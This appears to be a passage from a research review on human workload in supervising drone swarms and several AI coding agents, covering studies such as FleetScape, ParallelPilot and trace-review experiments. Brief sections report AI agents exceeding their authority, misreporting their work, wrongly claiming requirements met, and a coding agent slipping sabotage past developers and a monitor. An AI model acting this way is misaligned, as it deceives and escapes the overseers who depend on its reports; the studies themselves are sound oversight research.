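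The paper's title refers to a "swarm of 100", but 74 different physical robots set out during the first 35 minutes of visitors' day, many of them more than once, and the number active at any moment fell steeply as mock hazards disabled them. In a later shift, a commander had more than 100 simulated robots on tasks at once, and workload stayed mostly in the normal range. Walker and colleagues report up to 226 robots under one commander's control, but this count includes idle ones. The commander also had help from people who changed batteries, watched for danger and ran the software that assigned robots to tasks.

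### When commanders had to pick robots one by one

After the exercise, both commanders said that choosing individual robots raised their workload. One felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the automatic assignment. The software could send a mixture of real and simulated drones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. Robots also sometimes failed without reporting a fault, so the software kept choosing them. The commander had to remember which robots had behaved oddly and select others by hand.

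Late in a mission, commanders often had to place a robot within a few feet of a target, while allowing for errors in the reported positions of both. They had to zoom in to do this, which hid much of the rest of the town. They used the same headset in the opening phase, when one signal could send out dozens of robots. The extra work came from losing group commands and reliable automation, although fatigue and technical failures make it hard to tell how much each contributed.

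Changes to the interface over the programme support the same conclusion. Commanders issued an average of 33 tactics per shift in an earlier exercise and 147 in the final one. They used virtual reality in both, and Walker and colleagues think the most likely reasons for the increase were quicker menus and better mission plans. A higher count is not always an improvement, since a commander who has to direct robots one by one also issues more tactics. But the average number of robots on tasks also rose, which suggests that the changes helped.

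These shifts lasted one to three and a half hours, much longer than the sessions in the small comparative experiments. One commander consistently felt physically tired near the end of shifts longer than three hours, but thought sitting down would have fixed this. Neither commander described the headset as a major cause of workload. But both were developers who had used it for years, so they are unlikely to represent people who find headsets uncomfortable.

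In the last shift, the two commanders shared the swarm and each took half of the area. Adams and colleagues had sensor data for only one of them. That commander's estimated workload never reached overload, and the commander felt that sharing had lowered it. The other reported a higher workload because of the extra conversation and the effort of working out who had caused events near the boundary.

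### More drones, more output and less awareness

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested how awareness changes with fleet size. Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, supervised an inspection of five simulated buildings through a Quest 3 headset. The drones chose building surfaces and flew between 532 inspection points by themselves. The pilots relaunched drones after charging, took over when a drone lost its GPS signal or risked a collision, and could reroute drones to speed up the inspection.

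Each pilot did three seven-minute missions, one each with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in an order that varied between pilots. Xu and colleagues stopped each mission three times for SAGAT questions and asked for a Bedford workload rating at the end.

| Average | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
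| Bedford workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected by the whole fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The last row multiplies the number per drone by the number of drones. Fifteen drones inspected more than twice as many points as five did, but the pilots' awareness of drone status was 29 per cent lower. A company that counted only inspected points would choose the largest fleet, even though its pilot would know less about which drones had stopped and why.

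The second increase in fleet size added about 100 points, compared with 184 for the first. Part of the reason may be that few points were left to add. If each point counts only once, 15 drones could average at most 35.5 points each (532 / 15), so the fall to 32.1 doesn't necessarily mean that the pilots supervised them badly.

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones while maintaining awareness. Their scores suggest that ten is too many, because almost all of the fall in awareness of drone status came between five and ten. However, the questions also became harder as fleets grew, because pilots had more stopped drones to keep track of. The simulation was set to produce an average of 0.4 GPS failures per drone in each mission, or two with five drones and six with fifteen.

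Other questions may have become easier as the fleet grew. Pilots had to name the buildings where drones were working, and their average score rose from 0.65 with five drones to 0.80 with fifteen. The score was the number of buildings in both the pilot's answer and the true list, divided by the number in at least one of them. A pilot who always answered "all five" would score 3 / 5 = 0.6 if drones were working on three buildings, but 1 if they were working on all five, which is more likely with a large fleet. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the layer of scanned points on the sandtable, but guessing could explain some of it.

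The size of these changes is uncertain because there were only six pilots and their Bedford ratings varied widely, with standard deviations above 2 for every fleet size. The direction of the changes is more convincing, because the pilots' self-rated awareness also fell each time the fleet grew, and several said they lost track of details with 15 drones.

### From planning to handling exceptions

The pilots changed how they worked as the fleet grew. One said he rerouted drones in the smallest fleet to finish the smaller buildings first. In the largest, he had no capacity left for such improvements and concentrated on keeping the drones safe. He took manual control only when the autopilot couldn't solve a problem. Another thought manual piloting was unsuitable with 15 drones. A third repeatedly ran through a mental checklist that included the spread of the drones, finished surfaces, warning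 sounds and batteries.

Xu and colleagues' timings help explain the change. In trial runs with three other pilots, rerouting a drone took about 51 seconds, dealing with a GPS failure or collision warning took 38, and relaunching took 5. Xu and colleagues expected each drone to need 0.4 reroutes and 0.4 manual rescues per seven-minute mission, and a relaunch about every 526 seconds. This work would take up the following share of a pilot's time.

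| Fleet | With rerouting | Without rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 drones | 47% | 23% |
| 10 drones | 94% | 46% |
| 15 drones | 141% | 69% |

A pilot can't do all of this work for 15 drones. Rerouting is the easiest part to give up, because the drones keep inspecting without it, whereas a drone that has lost its GPS signal stops and waits. Without rerouting, the pilot is busy 69 per cent of the time, just below the 70 per cent at which performance got worse in earlier studies. The timings come from only three people, so the percentages are approximate.

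One pilot saved time another way, by setting routes before the drones took off. Others wanted more planning before the flight, or suggested controlling drones in groups by the building they were inspecting. CCAST's interface already had mission plans and groups.

Pilots can supervise by handling exceptions only if the software raises an alarm when something goes wrong. In FleetScape, the interface marked a drone's signal as lost when its position uncertainty exceeded one metre, and the autopilot stopped and signalled for help. CCAST's robots sometimes failed without triggering an alarm, and the commanders noticed because they remembered how those robots had behaved earlier. A pilot who has a larger fleet and follows each drone less closely is less likely to notice such a failure. Fifteen drones may therefore be manageable in a simulation with dependable alarms but too many in the field.

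### Why the sandtable needed a flat map and text

Xu and colleagues originally planned to make the sandtable the only workspace. Pilots who tried early versions also needed an overview that stayed still and a compact list of alerts, so the final system added a flat map and a text status board. Most pilots put the map on the left, the sandtable in front, the status board on the right and the selected drone's camera view above the sandtable.

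The pilots still used the sandtable more than any other display. It showed where a drone was in relation to a building, and one pilot said that being able to walk around it made them more confident about flying without watching the camera feed. But zooming in hid the drones outside the selected area, and moving drones were hard to select when they were close together. Pilots then had to find the drone on the status board. One pilot also looked at the flat map when he couldn't tell which way to turn the 3D view.

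An early version of FleetScape automatically turned, zoomed and followed whichever drone the pilot selected. This helped pilots view the drone sooner but disrupted their awareness of the rest of the mission, so Xu and colleagues replaced it with a gentler zoom. CCAST's saved viewpoints similarly made commanders lose their bearings. Both teams found that quickly changing the view in a headset can make users lose the overview that the sandtable was supposed to provide.

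A sandtable is also only as accurate as the data it receives. In FleetScape, a drone that lost its GPS signal could appear up to three metres from its true position, so pilots used the sandtable for rough positioning and the camera for precise movements. The problem was worse in one CCAST shift, when position reports arrived at least half a minute late. The commander kept sending out robots but described it as "flying blind". A detailed 3D scene can make old or inaccurate positions look more reliable than they are, unless the display shows their age or uncertainty.

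These additions fit the evidence from ordinary screens, which supports combining 3D and flat views. They also require the pilot to move between four displays, which brings back some of the switching costs.

### Separating the headset from the autonomy

Neither team tested a flat display, so their results can't show whether a headset lowers workload or lets one person supervise more robots. FleetScape shows that even with a sandtable, awareness of individual drones can fall as the fleet grows. The same pilots might have done better or worse with a 3D scene, map and status board on monitors. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that their interface is hard to compare with existing methods, because they knew of no earlier attempt at the same task.

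With a larger hillside fleet, group commands could matter much more than the display. Suppose the fire service supervisor has 40 drones, and each needs a 15-second instruction every five minutes. Instructing them one by one would take 600 seconds, but she has only 300. A headset that cut each instruction to 10 seconds would reduce the total to 400 seconds, which is still too long. If she could instruct the drones in eight groups of five, at 15 seconds each, the work would take 120 seconds, even on an ordinary monitor.

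Drones that need individual help can quickly use up the time saved by supervising in groups. If three of the 40 drones need 40 seconds of help each, the supervisor's work doubles from 120 to 240 seconds, or 80 per cent of her time. Something similar happened to CCAST's commanders late in their missions. A better view of the three drones might help her then, but so would automation that needed intervention less often.

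There is some direct evidence that group commands can work without a headset. Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) report the results of their tablet trial with a simulated swarm in *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces*. People marked dangerous areas for the robots to avoid and swiped to push nearby robots in one direction, but they could not select a single robot. They kept more than half of the robots working in nearly 94 per cent of tasks, and got more than half to the target in about two-thirds of tasks. The task was simpler than searching a town, with no buildings to enter or walls to inspect, so the trial doesn't show that a tablet could replace CCAST's sandtable.

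A headset is more likely to help when the supervisor has to choose a particular wall or steer a drone between two buildings. To test this, experimenters could give pilots FleetScape's automation, flat map and status board in every condition, and show the 3D model either in a headset or on a monitor. They would need to repeat the comparison with different fleet sizes, with and without group commands. Some drones should also fail without raising an alarm.

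## The load of supervising several AI software agents

A sandtable can show that a drone has stopped or strayed, but an AI agent has no position to show. Its state consists of the text it has written, the files it has changed and how it has interpreted the request. Suppose a developer maintains the fire service's drone software with four coding agents. Agent 1 is adding a forecast of each drone's remaining flying time to the supervisor's map. It reports that it has finished and that its tests pass, but it has assumed calm weather, in which a drone uses 2 per cent of its battery a minute. Drone 4 has 40 per cent left and is using 3 per cent a minute in a strong wind, so the map will show 20 minutes when the drone has about 13.

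The developer can see at a glance that agent 1 has finished. To find the mistake, he has to realize that wind matters, and he has to read the code or test the map with data from a windy day.

Agents also write faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produced 34 to 47 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, while an average adult reads about 5. Three agents writing at that speed would produce text 19 to 26 times as fast as the developer could read it. The paper also cites a figure from the AI company Anthropic of about 3,200 words for a single request to its agent, which would take more than 13 minutes to read. The comparison overstates the load, because agents spend some of their time waiting for tests to run and developers don't need to read every line of a log, though they do have to decide what to skip.

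A neglected drone uses up battery while it waits for its supervisor, whereas a neglected agent usually loses only time. An agent that carries on with a wrong assumption is more dangerous, because it shows no sign of needing attention.

### The "brain fry" survey

In 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, reported a survey of 1,488 US workers in *Harvard Business Review*. Fourteen per cent reported "brain fry", a mental fatigue that the researchers link to using and overseeing AI tools. Heavy oversight of AI was associated with 14 per cent more mental effort and 19 per cent more information overload. Self-rated productivity fell when workers used more than three tools.

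The survey can't establish that overseeing AI caused the strain. Employers may give the most AI tools to people whose jobs are already the most demanding, and overloaded people may try more tools to catch up. Suppose people in steady jobs use two or three tools and rate their productivity at 7 out of 10, while people in hectic jobs use four or five and rate it at 5. The average rating would drop after the third tool even if adding or removing a tool made no difference to anyone's productivity.

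The results don't set a limit of three agents either, because the number of tools a person uses can differ from the number of agents they supervise. The fire service's developer runs four agents in one tool, and someone else might use five tools one after another without leaving any of them to work unattended. Self-rated productivity may also differ from actual output, since a person can feel scattered while getting more done. Finding a limit would require an experiment that randomly assigns people different numbers of agents and measures how much of the resulting work is correct. The survey is better evidence that a sizeable minority of workers find AI tiring, and it reached far more people than the interviews and experiments with developers have.

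### How developers keep track of their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked for the same large technology company. The developers did much of their oversight before an agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete, discussed a plan with it and split the job into small pieces. They found it hard to judge how much detail an agent needed, and some explained things that would have been obvious to a colleague.

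They rarely watched an agent while it worked, relying instead on rough signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was possible because the work was split into small pieces that each finished quickly. If so, careful planning reduces the load of monitoring by moving some of the effort to an earlier stage.

Reviewing the finished code was harder, mainly because the developers had not written it. One of them spent a long time working out how to change a font size. After each correction, they had to review the code again because the agent might have changed other parts of it. To save effort, some assumed that the agent had done what its plan said, or that passing tests meant the code was correct. Neither shortcut would catch agent 1's mistake if its plan never mentioned wind and it wrote its own tests on the same assumption.

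In June 2026, Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly ran several agents at once. Eight usually ran three. Each developer's maximum was between three and eight, except that one had also sent small, separate problems to 20 agents in the cloud. On average, the developers did 45 per cent of their coding with several agents in parallel and 49 per cent with one agent.

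Developers started running more agents to fill the time they spent waiting for one to finish. But one developer who ran five or six said he was almost always answering their questions or redirecting them.

Long and colleagues group the developers' habits into five practices: planning the work, isolating the agents from one another, logging what they do, observing them, and triaging (deciding which agent needs help first). Eleven of the 14 developers divided the work so that agents would not interfere with each other's output. Seven kept written notes because they forgot what they had asked for. Ten arranged their windows so that they could see every agent at a glance, although the windows were often too small to show detail.

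Even so, they missed updates whenever they turned away. They most often missed questions and errors, the signals that needed an immediate response. Keeping every agent in view, as some headset interfaces also aim to do, was therefore not enough to make people notice updates.

### Testing a planner, a log and a dashboard

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to support these practices on ordinary screens. Its planner reads a list of tasks, identifies those that depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes what order to do them in and how to divide them among agents. Its log stores everything each agent does, with a medium-length summary and a very short one. The dashboard shows one card per task. A card is blue while an agent is working, green when the agent reports it has finished, and blinking yellow when it needs attention. The developer then opens that agent's window to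 reply.

Sixteen developers from the same company tried ParallelPilot in August 2026. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 called themselves beginners or only somewhat experienced at it. Each worked on two small apps, one with ParallelPilot and one without, and Long and colleagues varied the order and which app was paired with the tool. For each app, participants had up to 20 minutes to work on six tickets, which are short descriptions of a change to make. They had a laptop and two monitors in both conditions. Without ParallelPilot, they used GitHub's Copilot agent and could still open several sessions, ask for a plan and take notes.

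| Average | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Disruption from switching between agents (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
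| Clear picture of overall progress (1 to 7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Feeling in control of the agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed 63 per cent more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot. They ran about one more agent at peak, but rated the effort of tracking their agents much lower. After correction for the number of tests, the differences in the first seven rows were statistically significant. The difference in knowing what each agent was working on narrowly missed significance, and the differences in the last two rows were not significant.

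The trial may understate the gain in speed. Fourteen of the 16 developers completed all six tickets with ParallelPilot, compared with eight without it, so many of them had no tickets left on which to show further improvement. Six of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first also applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for example by asking which tasks shared files, and this would have narrowed the measured difference.

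Other features of the trial make the gain less certain. Long and colleagues checked that the code contained the reported changes, but they neither asked participants to review it nor measured how well participants could verify it. A ticket could therefore count as complete even if its code contained a mistake like agent 1's. The sessions were also short enough for participants to remember much of what they had asked for, which is harder over a whole day.

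ParallelPilot combines a dashboard, a planner and a log, so the trial can't show how much the dashboard contributed. Participants rated the dashboard 6.88 out of 7 for usefulness, the planner 6.63 and the log 5.09. But people who reported a larger improvement in coordination tended to have a larger increase in tickets completed, while those who reported a larger improvement in monitoring tended only to feel more efficient. This is weak evidence because the trial had only 16 participants, but it suggests that the planner may have increased output more than the dashboard did.

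### Sharing one person's answers among several agents

A dashboard can show the developer that three agents have questions, but it doesn't show which to answer first or whether an agent could have found the answer without him. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, each agent lacks one piece of information. It can search the records for it, get on with work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the person a question, go on searching, and withdraw the question if the search succeeds. In each period the person is available with probability *a* and can answer one question. The aim is to keep the total cost low, where

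- *w* is the cost of each period in which a task remains unfinished,
- *c* is the cost of a search,
- *κ* is the cost of interrupting the person with a question, and
- *η* is the cost of the person's time in answering it.

Suppose agent 1 had realised that it didn't know whether to allow for wind. Let *p* be the probability that the project's records contain the answer, and *α* the probability that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

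*q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)*

With *p* = 0.6 and *α* = 0.5, the chance of finding the answer is 0.30 on the first search, then 0.21, 0.14, 0.08 and 0.04 on the next four, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there.

If the agent has already asked, has no other work left and finds the person busy, another search is worthwhile as long as

*q(k) × (η + w / a) > c*

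The bracketed term is what a successful search saves, which is the person's time and an average wait of 1 / *a* periods. If *w* and *η* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, the term equals 3. After four failures, the expected saving is 0.043 × 3 = 0.13, which is more than *c*, so the agent should search again. After five, it is 0.022 × 3 = 0.07, which is less than *c*, so the agent should wait. The best time to first ask depends on *κ*, the penalty for interrupting. The agent should ask at once if *κ* is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if *κ* is 3, and after three if *κ* is 8.

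Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do is sometimes a reason for an agent to ask its question sooner. The following example keeps the same costs, sets *κ* to 1, and assumes that the records have an even chance of holding the answer and that a single search settles the matter. The expected total costs are as follows.

| Agent's situation | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
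| One period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching. An agent with other work can do that work while the person answers, but not while it searches. The chance that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but the overall loss is smaller. Asking fewer questions therefore does not always make better use of the supervisor.

Competition between agents complicates the choice further. In another of the model's examples, the person is always available and three agents have no other work. The penalty for an unfinished task is 4 per period for agent A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. There is a 75 per cent chance that the records contain A's answer and a 10 per cent chance that they contain B's, but they never contain C's. A single search carries a penalty of 0.01 and settles whether the answer is there. Interrupting the person and getting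 an answer each carry a penalty of 0.05.

| Agents that need an answer | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only A and B, the penalty for answering A while B searches is 5 for the delay, 0.10 for the question and 0.01 for the search. B's search fails nine times out of ten, and B then needs another period and an answer, which adds 0.9 × 1.10 = 0.99 on average. The total is 6.10, slightly less than for the opposite order.

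Adding C reverses the order in which the developer should answer A and B. If the developer answers A first, B and C will probably both still be waiting. If the developer answers B first, A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving only C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so no urgency score that looks at each agent separately can give the right order in both cases. A dashboard that sorted questions by such a score would sometimes direct the developer to the wrong one.

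Calculating the best choice for every combination of agents quickly becomes impractical as agents are added. Wang and colleagues calculate how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing a person, and add up these "prices". If two agents can get their answers only from the person and have no other work, the price is the smaller of their delay costs divided by *a*. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, the price is 1 / 0.5 = 2. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's average cost was 0.07 per cent higher than that of the best possible choice, and 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of simple rules such as always asking the person. Its advantage over a similar method that ignored competition for the person's time grew from 2.3 per cent with four tasks to 12.1 per cent with 48.

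Wang and colleagues also had real AI agents carry out sets of four purchasing tasks, with a script in place of the person. When the script was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, pricing the competition saved an average of 11.2 per cent, though the saving varied widely over the ten sets, with a standard deviation of 27 per cent. When the script was always available and searches were expensive, it saved nothing. Rationing questions seems to matter mostly when the supervisor is hard to reach.

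These tests used a modelled supervisor rather than a real one, who always answers correctly, never tires and takes no longer to answer questions about unfamiliar tasks than familiar ones. The developer might do better to answer two questions about the same app together, even if a third is more urgent, because switching between apps takes him time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people often answer several questions in one sitting, which the model leaves out.

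The model also covers only questions that an agent asks. In the original example, agent 1 assumed calm weather without asking, so no ranking of questions would have alerted the developer to the mistake.

### Knowing that an agent needs attention and judging its work

In the ParallelPilot trial, ratings for noticing when an agent needed help rose by 2.56 points on a seven-point scale, while ratings for feeling in control rose by 0.38 and for success in redirecting agents by 0.19. The trial had only 16 participants, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. The published p-value for feeling in control is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 1.3, which is still smaller than the rise for noticing. When Long and colleagues asked which condition made the agents' work easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and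 three chose working without it.

A yellow card shows the developer which window to open, but not whether the agent's approach is sound or what instruction would correct it. Some of the difficulty may come from the agents themselves, and no display would fix that part. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that an agent rarely recovered once it had gone astray, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

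An overview might even make judging harder. Two participants said that checking each agent by hand, as they usually did, refreshed their memory of what it was doing. Another felt that he was giving up his own understanding of the work with ParallelPilot, and a fourth was less inclined to ask follow-up questions or inspect the code closely. These comments come from only four people, but they fit the idea that people memorise less when information is easy to reach.

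In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how much of an agent's trace to show. The trace contains the agent's steps, its reasons for them and screenshots of the web pages it visited. They ran three studies with 12 people each, using an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

In the first study, people had the full trace and ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 results were wrong. The most common error, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated the youth price when it couldn't find it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Many participants found the trace long and repetitive.

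The second study tried three shorter versions. People caught 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text that linked to the evidence, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements, whether the agent had met them, and the assumptions it had made. Each version came with different tasks, which could explain some of the difference.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the steps looked reasonable. Agent 1's steps would look reasonable too, since it reads the battery level, divides it by the rate of use and shows the result. A list of its assumptions would be more likely to reveal the mistake, if the list included "calm weather".

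For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full trace and linked each item to the relevant step. Each participant judged four finished answers with this version and four with the plain trace, and half of the answers were wrong. When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new version and 271 with the plain trace. Their overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new version and 73 per cent with the plain trace.

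That small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people rejected when they had only the plain trace. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version. Their confidence, rated on a scale from 1 to 7, did change.

| Decision | Plain trace | Trace with linked list |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
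| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the plain trace, people were less confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the correct ones, while with the linked list they were about equally confident in both. This is a loss for a supervisor, who could use her doubts to decide what to recheck. People accepted only 11 wrong answers with each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

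The list may have misled people because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues based it on the agent's own account, so it showed a green tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. They suspect these prominent ticks added to people's confidence. Checking each requirement independently of the agent would at least not repeat the agent's mistakes automatically.

### Failures that are hard to notice

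A warning doesn't guarantee a good decision either. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had slipped into its work. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56 per cent accepted the malicious code. Developers who missed the sabotage most often did so because they had barely reviewed the code. Deliberate sabotage is probably harder to spot than many ordinary mistakes, but developers usually get no warning of an ordinary mistake.

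In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for failures by AI agents and sorted the failures into 23 categories. These included agents exceeding their authority, misreporting what they had done or running without making progress. The researchers then described such failures to 73 experienced users. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice.

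People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than other people did. They may have learned what to look for, or some of the others may have experienced it without noticing. Either explanation is possible because participants gave opinions about descriptions of failures and did not have to detect any.

One of the failures people had experienced most often was an agent running without making progress. A dashboard can help in some cases by showing how long an agent has been inactive. It helps less when the agent keeps repeating a failed step, because the activity looks like progress.

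In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervisors get worse at the job the longer they do it. People who have to approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and people who leave the work to agents lose the skill they need to judge it. The paper draws on research into earlier automation, studies of AI use and users' own accounts, and reports no new experiment. Its recommendations include rotating supervisors, giving them practice at the underlying work and adding pauses that make them think before they approve a request.

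One ParallelPilot participant reported thinking less hard when using it. A 20-minute session can't show whether skill declines over months, and the remedies have drawbacks. For example, a pause before each approval increases the time a supervisor spends on each agent.

### How checking limits the number of agents

The difference between noticing and judging has a large effect on fan-out. Suppose each of the developer's agents works alone for 12 minutes, and he then needs one minute to answer its question or give it a new task. He could keep 12 / 1 + 1 = 13 agents busy. If he also spends four minutes checking each result, fan-out falls to 12 / 5 + 1 = 3.4. Four minutes is realistic for a small task, since people in the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took nearly that long on average to judge one answer.

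| Case | Time working alone | Answering and assigning | Checking | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 12 min | 1 min | 0 min | 13 |
| Every result checked | 12 min | 1 min | 4 min | 3.4 |
| Every result checked, better dashboard | 12 min | 0.5 min | 4 min | 3.7 |
| Every result checked, faster checking | 12 min | 1 min | 2 min | 5 |
| Every result checked, agents work longer | 24 min | 1 min | 8 min | 3.7 |

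When the developer checks everything, halving the checking time helps a good deal, but halving the time for answering and assigning barely helps. The last row is based on the assumption that an agent that works twice as long produces twice as much to check. Greater autonomy then adds very little to the number of agents a developer can supervise, whereas the hillside supervisor could run nearly twice as many drones if each could fly alone for twice as long. Agents gain more from autonomy when their results are quick to check, for example when a reliable test by someone else already covers them.

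The developer can also choose to check only some of the work. He might read every line of the flying-time forecast, because a fire crew will depend on it, and glance at a change to the colours on the map. Developers in the 2025 interviews similarly reviewed code for established products closely but let agents work freely on prototypes. Checking selectively lets him run more agents, as long as he can tell in advance which tasks are risky.

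Participants in the ParallelPilot trial expected to be comfortable supervising four agents with it and between two and three without it. They gave these estimates after a session in which they were not asked to review code. The estimates may fairly indicate how many agents they could keep busy, but they could probably supervise fewer if they were responsible for the results.

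## Immersive displays for work that has no physical location

A sandtable can show drone 4 at the point above the hillside where it is flying, but the developer's four coding agents have no physical location to show. Before he can supervise them in a headset, someone has to decide where to put each agent, what the distance between agents means, and what an agent's height represents. Databases and network traffic pose the same problem. *Spatial Orientation in VR based Software Cities* (2021) describes software as immaterial, with no natural appearance, and notes that 3D models of it generally lack the varied objects and fine textures that help people find their way in the real world.

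Invented meanings can mislead. Suppose a designer draws each agent as a block whose height shows how many minutes the agent has been running and whose base area shows how many files it has changed. Agent 2 has run for 20 minutes and changed 3 files, and agent 3 has run for 6 minutes and changed 12. The blocks have volumes of 60 and 72, so agent 3's block looks slightly bigger, but the developer has no use for minutes multiplied by files.

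Position is harder to choose. If the distance between two agents' blocks shows how many files the agents share, the blocks have to move as the agents work, and the developer can't learn where they are. Keeping the blocks still would let him learn their places, but the distances would no longer show how many files the agents share. Drones also move, but the supervisor wants to follow their movement, and the hillside beneath them doesn't move.

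### Remembering where things are

The best reason to give each agent a place in the display is that people are good at remembering where they left things. A developer who always keeps the database agent at the lower left can turn to it without reading the titles of six windows. A headset also has room for every agent's log, code and test results, which would overlap on a small screen.

In 1998, Robertson and colleagues tested memory for places with the Data Mountain, a sloping surface drawn in 3D on an ordinary monitor. People put small pictures of web pages anywhere on the slope and later had to find them again. They did better than people who used the Favorites list in Microsoft's web browser. However, the Data Mountain also let people arrange pages freely and recognise them by their pictures. A 2D layout can do both, so the third dimension may not explain the result.

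In 2001, Andy Cockburn and Bruce McKenzie isolated the effect of the third dimension by comparing a system modelled on the Data Mountain with an otherwise identical flat version. People stored and found pages slightly, but not significantly, faster with the flat version, yet they preferred the 3D one. In 2002, Cockburn and McKenzie varied how freely people could use depth when arranging pictures of web pages, both on a computer and in physical models. People performed worse the more freely they could use depth, and they found the deeper arrangements more cluttered. Since this also happened with the physical models, poor computer graphics can't be the whole explanation, and a better headset might not remove the problem.

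These experiments support giving things a fixed place, but not spreading them out in depth. The documents in them also stayed where people put them, whereas an agent may finish its task in 12 minutes. Suppose the developer needs 3 seconds to find a window on each of his first five visits, and 1 second once he has learned its place. He gets no benefit if the window belongs to a task that ends after three visits, but if it belongs to a long-running project that he visits 40 times a day, he saves 35 × 2 = 70 seconds on the first day. Fixed places should therefore go to things that last, such as the map software or the database. The developer can arrange windows on two monitors the same way.

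### Software as a city

The best-known attempt to give software a geography is CodeCity, which shows each file as a building and each folder as a district. In *CodeCity*, Moreno-Lumbreras, Minelli and colleagues (2022) compared a city on an ordinary screen with the same city in a Quest 2 headset. The base of a building showed how many functions (named blocks of code) the file contained, and its height showed the number of lines per function, so its volume showed the total lines of code. Colour showed the number of separate paths the program could take through the code. The software placed the buildings in spirals, partly because the original layout moved existing buildings whenever someone added a file.

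In each of two experiments, half the participants used the screen and half used the headset. They had to find the part of the city that contained the program's tests and the three files that ranked highest on measures such as the number of functions.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 | 26 |
| Average time per task, screen | 2 min 20 s | 2 min 16 s |
| Average time per task, headset | 1 min 8 s | 1 min 24 s |
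| Files named in exactly the right order | Screen better by about 20% | Headset better in four of five tasks |
| Named files that were in the true top five | Similar | Similar |
| Rated difficulty | Similar | Similar |

People using the headset were significantly faster on every task, though only four of the seven differences in the second experiment would remain significant after correcting for seven tests. The published effect sizes are too large. Six of the seven in the second experiment equal 1, which would mean that every headset user was faster than every screen user. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen headset user was faster than a randomly chosen screen user 73 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the task, which is still a large advantage.

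The accuracy results changed direction between the experiments, and Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues tested only the times for statistical significance, so there is no good evidence of a difference in accuracy. The evidence on load is even weaker, because participants rated only how difficult they found each task and didn't fill in the NASA-TLX. A few more headset users than screen users found some tasks difficult, which Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues attributed to unfamiliarity with the headset. Participants worked much faster in the headset but did not find the tasks any easier.

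The controls account for some of the difference in time. Headset users could walk around the city or crouch to compare the heights of buildings. Screen users moved with keys, and several of them struggled. Before the second experiment, everyone practised in a training city, and the headset's average lead on the four tasks in both experiments fell from 91 to 64 seconds. Practice may have helped the screen users, but the experimenters had also made the city smaller, moved it closer and stopped asking screen users to type their answers into a form. Some screen users still found the camera hard to move after practising.

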